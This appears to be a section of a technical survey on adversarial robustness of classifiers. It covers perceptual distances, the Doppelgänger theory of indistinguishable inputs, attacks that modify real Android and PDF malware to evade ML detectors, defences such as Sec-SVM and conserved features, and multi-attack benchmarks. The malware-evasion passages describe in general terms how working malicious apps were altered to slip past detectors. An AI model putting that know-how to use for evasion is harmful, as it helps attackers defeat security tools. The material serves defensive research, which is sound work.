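Adversarial training made CLIP agree with people more often even on unaltered images, by five points with the TeCoA method. Such training usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues suggest that it suppresses features that mean nothing to people and keeps those related to shape and content.

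The gains were smaller on BAPPS, an older collection of small image patches with distortions such as blur. The last metric in the table agreed with people on 74.9% of unaltered comparisons, but on 30.2% under the L∞ attack and 20.1% under the L2 attack, both still worse than guessing. The metrics were trained on L∞ perturbations, and the tests again limited the attacks by pixel norms, so the evidence for the metrics' robustness still depends on the norms that learned distances were meant to replace.

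A distance's vulnerability to attack also matters when no classifier is involved. A website might detect pornography by finding the most similar image in a labelled collection. Croce and colleagues attacked such a system with L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, which they computed using the distance but not the collection. The detection rate for explicit images fell from 95.6% to 5.4% with DreamSim, and from 92.2% to 75.0% with CLIP with FARE.

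### Images that people cannot tell apart

Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, defines robustness by whether people can tell inputs apart instead of by a distance. Two inputs are Doppelgängers if a person, at a given time and in a given context, cannot tell that they are different. A classifier is robust in this sense if it always gives two Doppelgängers the same answer.

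The relation "looks the same as" is often not transitive. Suppose that people notice a difference in brightness between two lights only when it is at least 10%. They cannot tell 100 from 109, or 109 from 118, but they can tell 100 from 118. Eight unnoticeable steps are enough to get from 100 to 200. If a classifier labels the first light "dim" and the last one "bright", its label must change between two lights that look the same, whatever training method is used.

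Kamberov groups together all inputs that a chain of unnoticeable steps can connect. A robust classifier that uses $m$ different labels exists only if there are at least $m$ such groups. With fewer groups, the classification problem is not well defined, because a chain of unnoticeable steps can lead from one class to another.

The set of all possible digital images seems to have only one group. Changing each pixel value by one colour level at a time can turn any image into any other in at most 255 steps, and a person would hardly notice a single step. So every classifier must have a boundary somewhere between images that look the same. A classifier could still be robust on real photographs, because the boundary may run through images that no camera would produce, such as blends of a cat and a truck. The theorem rules out a classifier that is robust on every possible image, but robust accuracy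 measures robustness only near actual test images.

Kamberov also uses the chains to define a distance. If the shortest chain between two inputs has $n$ steps, their distance is $n/(n+1)$, so Doppelgängers are $\frac12$ apart. A threshold of $\frac12$ therefore picks out exactly the pairs that look the same, although Kamberov argues that the neighbourhoods people perceive rarely have the structure that a metric would produce. The distance is hard to use in practice because computing it requires knowing in advance which pairs people can tell apart.

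The paper also questions the supposed trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Suppose that the classes are well defined and that every input, together with its Doppelgängers, makes up at least 1% of its class by probability. A classifier that gets more than 99% of each class right cannot misclassify an input and all its Doppelgängers in the same way, because it would then be wrong on at least 1% of that class. Every misclassified input must therefore have a Doppelgänger that the classifier labels differently, and removing all such conflicts would also remove all the errors.

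The argument is sound but hard to apply to photographs. The copies that look the same as a given picture of a dog are a tiny fraction of all dog pictures, so the required accuracy would be extremely close to 100%. Kamberov's results are theoretical, illustrated with a few pictures. Experiments would have to measure how often trained networks give different answers to images that people cannot tell apart.

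## Malware detectors, where features differ in how cheaply they can be changed

Whether a file is malware depends on what it does when it runs. An attacker can change a malicious file as much as necessary to get it past a detector, provided that the malicious part still works. The size of a change doesn't determine whether it will. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that an attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing, which is a large change in any norm but leaves the malware working. Removing a single script tag is a tiny change but may break the malware.

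### Feature vectors and working files

Most malware detectors convert a file $z$ into a list of features $x=\varphi(z)$, such as its size or whether it contains a script, and then classify the list. An attack in feature space changes $x$ directly, while an attack in problem space changes the file, which in turn changes $x$.

For photographs, changing the features is nearly the same as changing the image itself, because an attacker can set each pixel separately and the result is still an image. But many combinations of software feature values match no working file. For example, adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, so that change cannot also lower the feature for file size. Even when a suitable file exists, the attacker may not know how to construct it, because the map $\varphi$ from files to features usually has no inverse and no gradient. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping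 problem.

Many malware features are also binary, with a value of 1 if the file contains some item and 0 if it does not. The choice between norms then matters much less. Changing 15 binary features is a perturbation of size 15 in L0 and L1, $\sqrt{15}\approx 3.9$ in L2 and 1 in L∞. L0, L1 and L2 always rank these perturbations in the same order, and an L∞ limit allows either no change or every possible change. None of these norms accounts for some features being much harder to change than others.

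A weighted distance can include this. If changing feature $k$ costs $c_k$, the total cost of a perturbation is

$$\sum_k c_k|\delta_k|.$$

By the same dual-norm argument as for ordinary L1, an attacker with a budget of $\epsilon$ can lower the score of a linear detector with weights $w_k$ by at most $\epsilon\max_k |w_k|/c_k$. The defender can safely put more weight on features that are harder to change, meaning those with a larger $c_k$. For example, a weight of 10 on a feature with $c_k = 20$ lets the attacker lower the score by as much per unit of budget as a weight of 0.5 on a feature with $c_k = 1$. Döttling and colleagues used metrics of this kind in their theorem.

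Even this formula is too simple for most software, because adding a feature can be much easier than removing it. An app that requests one more permission works as before, but it may stop working if it loses a permission it needs.

### An Android detector with even weights

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) tried to force attackers to change many features at once. They worked with Drebin, a detector light enough to run on a phone. Drebin examines an Android app without running it and records which permissions, components, system calls and network addresses appear. This gave more than a million binary features, and the researchers kept the 10,000 that best separated malware from harmless apps. A linear support vector machine flags an app as malware if the app's score reaches a threshold.

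The data consisted of 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. An app counted as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it, and as harmless if none did. In each of ten runs, the researchers trained the detector on 30,000 randomly chosen apps, set aside another 30,000 for simulated attackers with limited knowledge, and tested it on the remaining 67,000 or so.

Their defence, Sec-SVM, adds upper and lower limits on every weight to the usual training problem:

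$$\min_{w,b}\;\tfrac12\|w\|_2^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big), \qquad w^{\text{lb}}\le w_k\le w^{\text{ub}}.$$

The sum penalizes training apps that the detector misclassifies or classifies only narrowly, and $C$ sets how much they count. Because no weight can be large, the detector has to rely on many features. An attacker who changes $K$ features can lower the score by at most $K$ times the largest absolute weight, which averaged about 2.5 for the ordinary detector and 0.5 for Sec-SVM. Lowering an app's score from 5 to zero would therefore take at least two changes against the ordinary detector and at least ten against Sec-SVM.

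The main test fixed each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless apps, and assumed an attacker who knew the detector completely. The ordinary detector's detection rate fell to 60% after the attacker changed two features, while Sec-SVM's fell to 60% after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues describe this as roughly a tenfold improvement, although the two figures give a factor of 7.5. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary detector. A third detector, which averaged 50 support vector machines, detected the most unaltered malware (over 96%), but its weights were less even than Sec-SVM's and it resisted attacks less well.

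Like any limit on the largest weight, the defence works well against an L1 attacker but not against one who can change every feature slightly, least of all an L∞ attacker. Binary features rule out such an attacker because they cannot be changed slightly, but pixel values can. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis and colleagues altered a handwritten 9 until linear classifiers took it for an 8. The classifier with a penalty on its largest weight resisted the sparse L1 attack better than a standard support vector machine did, but was worse at resisting the dense L2 attack. The example uses only one digit, so it illustrates the theory but does not test it properly.

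The evenness of a classifier's weights does not fully measure its security, even against sparse attacks. On PDF malware, Demontis and colleagues also tried a compromise that penalizes both the largest weight and the sum of the absolute weights. Its weights were less even than those of the standard machine, yet it was more secure. They attribute this to the simulated attacker being able to add keywords to a file but not remove any, whereas the measure of evenness treats both directions of change alike.

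Something similar happened with Sec-SVM, whose tuning procedure set a tighter limit on the weights of features typical of harmless apps than on those typical of malware. Adding harmless-looking features therefore achieved little, and the simulated attacks mostly removed suspicious features, which is harder to do in a real app. The limits were otherwise the same for all features. Demontis and colleagues suggest allowing larger weights on features that are harder to manipulate, but think these features are hard to identify reliably.

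No choice of weights helps once the attacker can change enough features. In one of the simulated attacks, malware ended up with feature vectors almost identical to those of harmless apps, and no learning algorithm can separate classes whose features no longer differ. The defence therefore depends on many features being difficult to change in practice. Demontis and colleagues argue that they are, because every change risks breaking the app or leaving traces of manipulation.

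### Working apps that evade the defence

That assumption failed when Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, modified real apps instead of feature vectors. They first set out four kinds of constraint that a realistic attack has to satisfy:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain changes to the file, perhaps adding code but not removing any.
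- **Preserved semantics.** The altered file must still do what the original did, which the attacker checks with a set of tests.
- **Plausibility.** A person who inspects the file must find it believable.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive ordinary cleaning steps, such as the removal of unused code, that take place before classification.

None of these constraints limits the number of features that change. For images, a norm budget is used in place of checking the second and third directly, since it is meant to keep the picture recognisable and the change hard to see. For software, both constraints have to be checked in other ways.

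A change to a real file rarely has exactly the effect that the attacker planned. If $T$ is the change to the file and $\delta$ the intended change to its features, the result is

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x+\delta+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ contains what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Code that adds one desired feature may need other components to be valid, and these have features too. The side effects can raise or lower the detector's score, and the attacker usually cannot calculate them in advance. They play a role like that of the projection in PGD, except that the allowed set here has no simple formula.

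Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack, which modifies the program itself, can exist only if some feature vector satisfies the corresponding feature-space constraints and fools the detector. So a detector that withstood every feature change a real attacker could produce would be safe from such attacks. Robustness to 15 changed features does not guarantee this, because an attacker may be able to change 50 features as easily as one.

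The experiment used 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious Android apps from 2017 and 2018. The ordinary detector and Sec-SVM were both trained on two-thirds of them. The attack added material from real harmless apps to malicious ones and left the malicious function intact. The attacker had complete knowledge of the detector. One version of the attack stopped as soon as the detector classified the app as harmless, and the other continued until the app looked like a typical harmless app.

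With both versions of the process and against both detectors, every app produced without a software error evaded detection. The process completed 85% to 90% of the apps aimed at the ordinary detector and 73% to 80% of those aimed at Sec-SVM. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research tool and exclude them from the success rate. If the failures count against the attack, it still succeeded on at least 73% of the malware in every setting. The lower completion rate for Sec-SVM may mean that larger changes break the tool more often, which would be a small practical benefit of the defence.

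Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, more than 50 on average. But one addition to an app can bring many features with it, so the extra changes did not make the attack much harder. The apps built to evade Sec-SVM differed little in their general statistics from those built to evade the ordinary detector, and most stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring the attacker's effort in an $L_p$ norm overestimates the robustness of the defence. Their results support this well for an attacker with full knowledge, but do not show how the attack would fare against a system that also runs suspicious apps and observes their behaviour. To check that the altered apps still worked, the researchers only installed and started each one on an emulator, and relied on the design of the method for the rest.

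The defence also reduced detection of unaltered malware more in this experiment than in the original one. The ordinary detector caught 5,330 (90%) of the 5,952 unaltered malicious apps in the test set, while Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69%). Pierazzi and colleagues attribute part of the loss to imperfect training in the new implementation.

Another defense is a monotonic detector, in which adding a feature never lowers the malware score, so an attacker gains nothing from additions. A linear detector is monotonic if it has no negative weights, which is the extreme case of tightly limiting the weights of harmless-looking features. Pierazzi and colleagues regard monotonic detectors as promising, but cite results on Windows malware in which these detectors raised many false alarms and detected 13% less malware on average. They also question whether an attacker could instead add a small malicious part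 to a harmless app.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) generalizes the monotonic approach. It rejects the small ball of perturbations used for images, because an attacker can alter almost any feature of a program by adding useless material to it. The paper links robustness to monotonic detectors in both directions, and proves in particular that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic detector applied to some underlying set of features. It therefore places the problem more in the choice of features than in the classifier. Finding features on which a monotonic detector is also accurate remains difficult.

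### Features that the attack cannot do without

Tong and colleagues measured how well training in feature space protects four PDF malware detectors, all support vector machines, against real attacks. SL2013 and Hidost use the file's structure, meaning which objects the file contains and how they refer to one another. The two versions of PDFRate use the file's content and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size. One version keeps the numbers, and the other records only whether each is zero.

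The real attack, EvadeML, repeatedly inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF, guided by the detector's scores. It runs the altered files in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to check that they are still malicious. The feature-space attack instead looks for a feature vector $x$ that minimises

$$f(x)+\lambda\|x-x_M\|_2^2,$$

where $f$ is the detector's malware score and $x_M$ the original malicious vector. A smaller $\lambda$ lets the attacker move further.

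In both kinds of training, the researchers attacked the detector, added the successful examples to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated this until the attack found nothing new or reached a fixed number of rounds. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files not used in training. The table gives the share of these files for which the attack failed.

| Detector | Features | No retraining | Retrained in feature space | Retrained on EvadeML |
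|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 binary | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 961 binary | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate | 135 numerical | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate, binary | 135 binary | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Training in feature space left the structure-based detectors far more vulnerable than training on the real attack did, but for PDFRate it worked at least as well. (With 100 files, the difference between 96% and 100% is too small to matter.) The binary PDFRate succeeded without any such training, which surprised the researchers. A likely reason is that an attacker can easily raise a count that is already above zero, but the binary version ignores the increase, much as rounding pixels removed small L∞ perturbations on MNIST.

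Giving the feature-space attacker more freedom by reducing $\lambda$ tenfold made the retrained SL2013 detector only slightly more robust and noticeably less accurate on ordinary files. Retraining on EvadeML, by contrast, hardly affected SL2013's accuracy on those files.

Tong and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without destroying the malicious function. If a PDF attack depends on a script, for example, the file must contain the object that holds the script. The feature-space attacker can delete that feature as easily as any other. Training against such an attacker probably makes the detector rely less on the features that a working attack has to keep.

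Statistical feature selection does not find the conserved features. A missing author name may be a good sign of malware in the training data, but only because attackers did not bother to add one. A script may be essential to the attack but also common in harmless files. Tong and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm that identifies conserved features by their connection to malicious behaviour, and found such features in all three detectors with binary inputs.

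They then repeated the feature-space training but did not allow the attacker to change conserved features. In effect, this treats any change to a conserved feature as infinitely large and leaves the rest of the distance as it was. With this rule, feature-space training also became effective for the structure-based detectors, and it still needed no sandbox or real malware variants.

Tong and colleagues also tested the detectors on several other real attacks, including one that hides conserved features from the detector. Detectors trained on EvadeML were fragile against these attacks, while those trained in feature space with conserved features stayed highly robust to all of them. This is probably because EvadeML produces only the kinds of variants its search tends to find, while the feature-space attacker can try any combination of the features it is allowed to change.

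### Cheap training examples against realistic attacks

Realistic adversarial examples take far longer to produce than unrealistic ones made by changing a feature vector directly. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects models against realistic attacks in text classification, botnet detection and malware classification. It found that such training can work, but only under specific conditions. This agrees with the PDF results, where the same training method worked with one set of features but not well enough with another. A defender therefore has to test a detector trained on unrealistic examples against at least one realistic attack before relying on it.

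In *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025), the attacker tries to change as few binary features as possible, subject to limits on which values are possible, while staying below the threshold of a second detector. The limits can rule out impossible changes, but every permitted change counts the same. If one addition to a real program alters 50 features, it counts as 50 changes, even though the attacker may have needed only one step.

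*REPLICANT* (2026) takes a problem-space approach, describing attacks that start from program changes whose effects on the features are already known. This avoids having to turn a feature vector back into a file. It also lists adversarial training among the few defences that have consistently shown robustness in experiments, though this doesn't settle which examples to train on.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares the two kinds of training for detectors that adapt as malware changes over time. One uses PGD perturbations of the features, and the other uses features extracted from real program files modified by the MalGuise attack. The PGD perturbations are fast enough to compute afresh for every small batch of training data, so they are updated as the detector changes during training. Modifying files takes too long for that, so the researchers generate the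 modified files in advance by attacking the undefended detector. Whether a file evades detection also depends on the detector's threshold, so they run the attack at three thresholds and combine the results.

Realistic examples prepared in this way may become outdated during training. When Tong and colleagues retrained the SL2013 detector against the EvadeML attack, they attacked the updated detector again in every round. The attack still found many new ways past the detector after the first few rounds, and began to fail significantly only after six. A fixed set of examples made against the original detector corresponds to the first of those rounds, so a defender who trains on real files may have to choose between realistic examples and up-to-date ones.

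## Benchmarks with attacks the defender was not told about

The PDF detectors that Tong and colleagues retrained on one real attack remained vulnerable to others. A developer who tests a classifier only on the attack used in training will miss such weaknesses. Researchers disagree about what to test instead. Some fix one norm and one maximum perturbation size so that results are comparable, while others reserve a varied set of attacks for the final test.

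### The case for one norm and one budget

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known leaderboard with a fixed norm. It ranks image classifiers by their robust accuracy in L∞ or L2, using AutoAttack. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) explain in *MultiRobustBench* that RobustBench concentrates on networks that always give the same output for the same input, have non-zero gradients and do not run an optimisation while classifying. White-box attacks can overestimate the robustness of networks that do not meet these conditions. The analysis-by-synthesis classifier for MNIST would not meet the last one, because it runs a search for each image.

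A fixed budget makes results comparable. Tramèr and Boneh's L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 71.0% at 4/255, while the best of the RobustBench networks that Talluri tested had about the same accuracy at 8/255, which allows changes twice as large. A norm also makes results easy to check, since anyone can calculate whether an altered image is within the budget without asking people what they see. The task is still hard enough to separate good defences from bad ones, because even the RobustBench network misclassified more than a quarter of the images under attack.

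*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers to state the threat model exactly, including what the attacker knows and may do. Others can then try to refute the claim that a defense is robust. The MNIST challenge needed an exact threat model because its limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel determined which images counted as successful attacks.

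*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that few real attackers have to keep their changes within a small norm ball, and many don't need to hide them. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads. The altered ad only has to work as an ad, and the advertisers can change their method whenever the blocker improves.

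Both arguments seem right. An exact threat model makes a claim testable without making it relevant to an attacker with other limits. The two aims are compatible, because a benchmark can define snowfall or a shape distortion as exactly as a norm ball.

### Six attacks reserved for testing

Kang and colleagues built such a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, for networks that may have trained on L∞ or L2 perturbations but not on its six test attacks. Three of these, the L1, elastic and JPEG attacks, also appeared in the group's study of transfer between perturbation types. The other three cover parts of the image:

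- The fog attack adjusts the parameters of an algorithm that computer graphics uses to draw fog.
- The snow attack sets the brightness and direction of snowflakes in random places.
- The Gabor attack overlays a striped noise pattern and adjusts properties such as the direction of the stripes.

All six attacks use gradients to find settings that mislead the network. Random fog or snow has little effect on a classifier. Kang and colleagues found that light snowflakes chosen by the attack did more damage than heavy random snowfall.

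The size parameters of these attacks have no common scale, so Kang and colleagues measured each attack's strength by how well a network can learn to resist it. As in their transfer study, they set each attack's range of budgets by training networks against it on 100 ImageNet classes. At the smallest budget, a trained network's accuracy is within three percentage points of 87%, roughly the accuracy of an ordinary network on unaltered images. The largest budget either reduces the trained network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. The budgets in this range double at each step, and Kang and colleagues kept the six at which the trained networks' accuracies best match those for the L∞ attack.

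Let $\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)$ be a classifier's accuracy under attack $A$ at the $k$-th budget, and $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)$ the best accuracy that any network trained on that attack achieved there. The classifier's score for the attack is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}.$$

For example, suppose that at the six budgets the specialised networks reach 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45% and 30%, and the classifier reaches 80%, 65%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The sums are 370 and 220, so the score is 100 × 220/370, or about 59. Averaging the six ratios would give 51, because the largest budgets, where all accuracies are low, would count for more. The summary score, mUAR, is the mean of these scores over the six test attacks.

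The table gives some of the results for ResNet-50 networks. The L∞ score is a UAR too, but does not count towards mUAR.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞ score | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2,400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2, 16/255 and 4,800/255 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

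Raising the L∞ training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the L∞ score by 17 points but lowered mUAR by almost five. An L∞ leaderboard would therefore rank these two networks in the wrong order for a defender who expects other attacks. Still, every L∞-trained network had more than twice the mUAR of the ordinary network, so L∞ training helped against attacks not used in training.

L2 training did even better, probably in part because its budgets were large, as in the group's earlier study. Training on both norms doubled the computation and added only 0.2 to the best score. A large gap remains, since networks trained on a single attack scored above 80 against that attack.

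Some defences improved mUAR without adversarial training. AugMix, which blends randomly edited copies of each training image, raised the mUAR of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly increased its accuracy on unaltered images. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its mUAR from 13.4 to only 19.0.

### Nineteen attacks and newer networks

By September 2023, the date of *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023), a summary of the revised benchmark, ImageNet-UA had grown considerably. In the full revision, which keeps the original title and date, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, present nineteen attacks, all of the form

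$$x_{\text{adv}}=A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon,$$

where $p$ is 2 or ∞. The attacks still have norm budgets, but the norm limits the hidden settings $\delta$ of an image-editing procedure $A$ instead of the change to the pixels. PGD can therefore search over these settings just as it searches over pixel values.

The main test uses eight attacks. Four of them, JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor, are kept from the first version. Wood overlays a pattern of concentric waves. Glitch greys out the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar. Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons. Pixel averages the colours within blocks to imitate low resolution. Developers may use the other eleven attacks to tune their defences.

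The new summary score is the plain average of a network's accuracies under the eight attacks. It is calculated at three attack strengths. Kaufmann and colleagues mainly report the middle one, and they ran a human study to check that people still recognise the images at that strength. The attacker has full access to the network. The defender must allow gradient computation and may not use the test attacks.

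The table also lists each network's lowest accuracy under any of the eight attacks. DINOv2 is a large vision transformer trained without labels on a huge image collection.

| Network and training | Unaltered | L∞, 4/255 | Average of eight | Lowest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |
| ViT-base, L∞ 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
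| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that L∞ robustness generalises poorly and recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline. The two ResNet-50 networks fit this conclusion, but L∞-trained networks with newer architectures rank second and third in the table. The ordinary ConvNeXt-V2, which has no L∞ robustness, also does better than both adversarially trained ResNets. Architecture and pretraining evidently matter at least as much as the training norm.

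The choice of attacks also affects the ranking. Under the JPEG attack, the L2-trained ResNet-50 keeps 39.7% accuracy and the L∞-trained one 6.9%. Without that attack, their averages would be 10.2% and 10.4%, so L2 training's advantage in this comparison comes entirely from one of the eight attacks. DINOv2 leads the L∞-trained vision transformer only because of the kaleidoscope attack, where DINOv2 scores 46.2% and the transformer 8.1%. Without it, the transformer would lead by 28.3% to 25.1%. A difference of a few points in such an average is therefore weak evidence that one defence is better than another against new attacks in general.

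Larger improvements came from combining methods. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix, a form of data augmentation, to L∞ training at 4/255 raised the average from 37.3% to 45.1%. A method that learns to generate noise covering several norms reached 51.1%. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this with 21.4% for the best single-norm network, but they also list an L2-trained network, apparently of the same architecture, at 45.8%, so the gain may be closer to five points.

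### Average and worst-case results in MultiRobustBench

ImageNet-UA only averages over its attacks. MultiRobustBench also ranks defences by their worst result, which matters more when the attacker can choose the method.

It describes a test as a game. The environment chooses a set $K$ of attacks that can occur, a smaller or equal set $K_{\text{learner}}$ that the learner knows about, and a tolerance $\gamma$. The learner trains a classifier $h$ using only the attacks in $K_{\text{learner}}$ and wins if

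$$\frac{\mathrm{err}(h;K)}{\min_{h^*}\mathrm{err}(h^*;K)}\le\gamma.$$

If the best possible classifier is wrong on 40% of the attacked images and $\gamma$ is 1.2, the learner can be wrong on up to 48%. The learner is compared with the best classifier because some attacks are too strong for any defence.

With full knowledge, the two sets are the same, as when the learner trains on several known norms. With partial knowledge, the learner knows only some of the attacks in $K$. With no knowledge, the sets share no attacks, for instance when the learner prepares for faint noise and the attacker covers part of the image with a conspicuous patch. None of the tested defences was trained on every attack in the benchmark, so none was a case of full knowledge.

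The benchmark tests 16 CIFAR-10 defences on nine types of attack: L1, L2, L∞, colour changes, StAdv, elastic distortions, two JPEG attacks and attacks within an LPIPS distance. Each type has 20 strengths, which makes 180 attacks per defence and 2,880 measurements in total. For every attack, Dai and colleagues divide the defence's accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack, and multiply by 100. They take either the average or the minimum of these ratios.

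The highest average was 67.76, for a network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations with additional data. Without the additional data, the same method averaged 63.54, less than the 65.44 of a network trained only on L2 perturbations with a million synthetic images. Adding norms therefore did not clearly help more than adding images.

The highest minimum score was 3.30, from a perceptually trained network with an added regularization term. Perceptual training alone scored 3.04. These scores are percentages of the specialised ResNet-18's accuracy, so the accuracies themselves are lower. If the ResNet-18 keeps 60% accuracy under the worst attack, a score of 3.30 corresponds to an accuracy of about 2%, compared with 10% for guessing. Union accuracy over all the attacks could be even lower.

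The low minimum means that an attacker who can search the whole suite defeats every defence tested. One weak result among 180 is enough to produce it, and the 180 include attacks much stronger than those used in training, so the networks do not necessarily fail against every new attack. Elastic distortions were the hardest type, and no defence averaged above 38.48 against them.

Dai and colleagues also measure how suddenly a defence fails. Their stability constant is the largest value of

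$$\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|},$$

where $P_1$ is an attack from training, $P_2$ is any attack of similar strength, and $s$ is the error rate of a ResNet-18 trained on the attack. A drop of 40 points in accuracy between two attacks whose strengths differ by two points gives a constant of 20. The network with the best average has a constant of 1,901. If both quantities are percentages, this must come from a pair of attacks whose estimated strengths differ by about 0.05 points or less, probably less than the random variation between training runs. The constant is therefore hard to interpret when it is large.

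In further experiments with perceptual training, longer training raised the average score but lowered the minimum, mainly because the networks became weaker against elastic attacks. Extra synthetic data raised the average to 69.14 and left the minimum about the same. Smaller ResNets generally scored higher than larger ones, although larger networks usually do better when the training and test attacks are the same.

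### When robustness extends to a larger threat model

These benchmarks measure how well robustness transfers, but they don't explain why it does. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) derives a condition that guarantees transfer. The defender trains on a source threat model $S$, and the attacker uses a target threat model $T$ that contains every perturbation in $S$ and others. For an L2 attack on an L∞-trained network, for example, $S$ is the L∞ ball and $T$ is the union of the L∞ and L2 balls.

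They split the classifier into a feature extractor $h$ and a final part that turns features into class scores. The variation of $h$ is the average, over the data, of the greatest distance between the features of two allowed versions of the same image:

$$V(h,T)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

Suppose that moving the features by a distance $r$ can change the scores by at most $\sigma r$, and that changing the scores by a distance $u$ can change the loss by at most $\rho u$. If $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the average worst-case losses under the two threat models, then

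$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

The most damaging version of an image in $T$ and the most damaging one in $S$ both belong to $T$, so their features differ by at most the greatest distance for that image, and their losses differ by at most $\rho\sigma$ times that distance. Averaging over the images gives the bound.

The defender can't compute $V(h,T)$ without knowing the target $T$, so Dai and colleagues ask whether low variation on the source $S$ guarantees low variation on $T$. They call a function that gives such a guarantee an expansion function. No expansion function exists if $S$ contains only the unaltered image, because variation on a single point is always zero, however sensitive the features are to real attacks.

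Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists between norm balls for linear features, so low variation in one norm limits variation in the other. However, the limit may be too loose to be useful. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 fits inside an L2 ball of radius 1.74, so perturbations in it can move linear features at most 1.74/0.5, or about 3.5, times as far as those in the L2 ball of radius 0.5. In the other direction, the factor can be as high as 16. For neural networks, they measured variation in hundreds of saved ResNet-18 models and found that a line with a fairly small slope bounded the target variation in every case they plotted, but they did not prove that this holds in general.

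Their method, variation regularization, adds the source variation to the usual adversarial training loss:

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2.$$

For a norm ball, the trainer computes the added term by running PGD on two perturbed copies of an image at once to push their features apart. Training then makes those features more alike. In most of the experiments, $h$ is the whole network, so the term limits changes in the class scores.

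The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. For StAdv, the attacker may choose between StAdv and the training attack. "All" also includes L∞ attacks at 12/255, L2 attacks at 1 and colour changes.

| Training | Unaltered | Training attack | StAdv | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| L∞ with variation term | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| L2, 0.5 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
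| L2 with variation term | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

The term raised union accuracy by 10 to 11 points without reducing robustness to the training attack, but the L∞-trained network lost ten points of accuracy on unaltered images. The same network's accuracy under the larger L2 attack also fell slightly, from 24.9% to 24.4%.

Adding the variation term to perceptual training helped most against attacks bounded by LPIPS distance. Accuracy under the Lagrangian attack rose from 9.8% to 30.8%, while accuracy against the union of L∞, L2, StAdv and colour attacks rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%. In a separate test on 100 ImageNet classes, using the later version of ImageNet-UA, perceptual training averaged 26.2% accuracy over the eight attacks, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-trained network. Adding the variation term raised the average for perceptual training to 29.5%.

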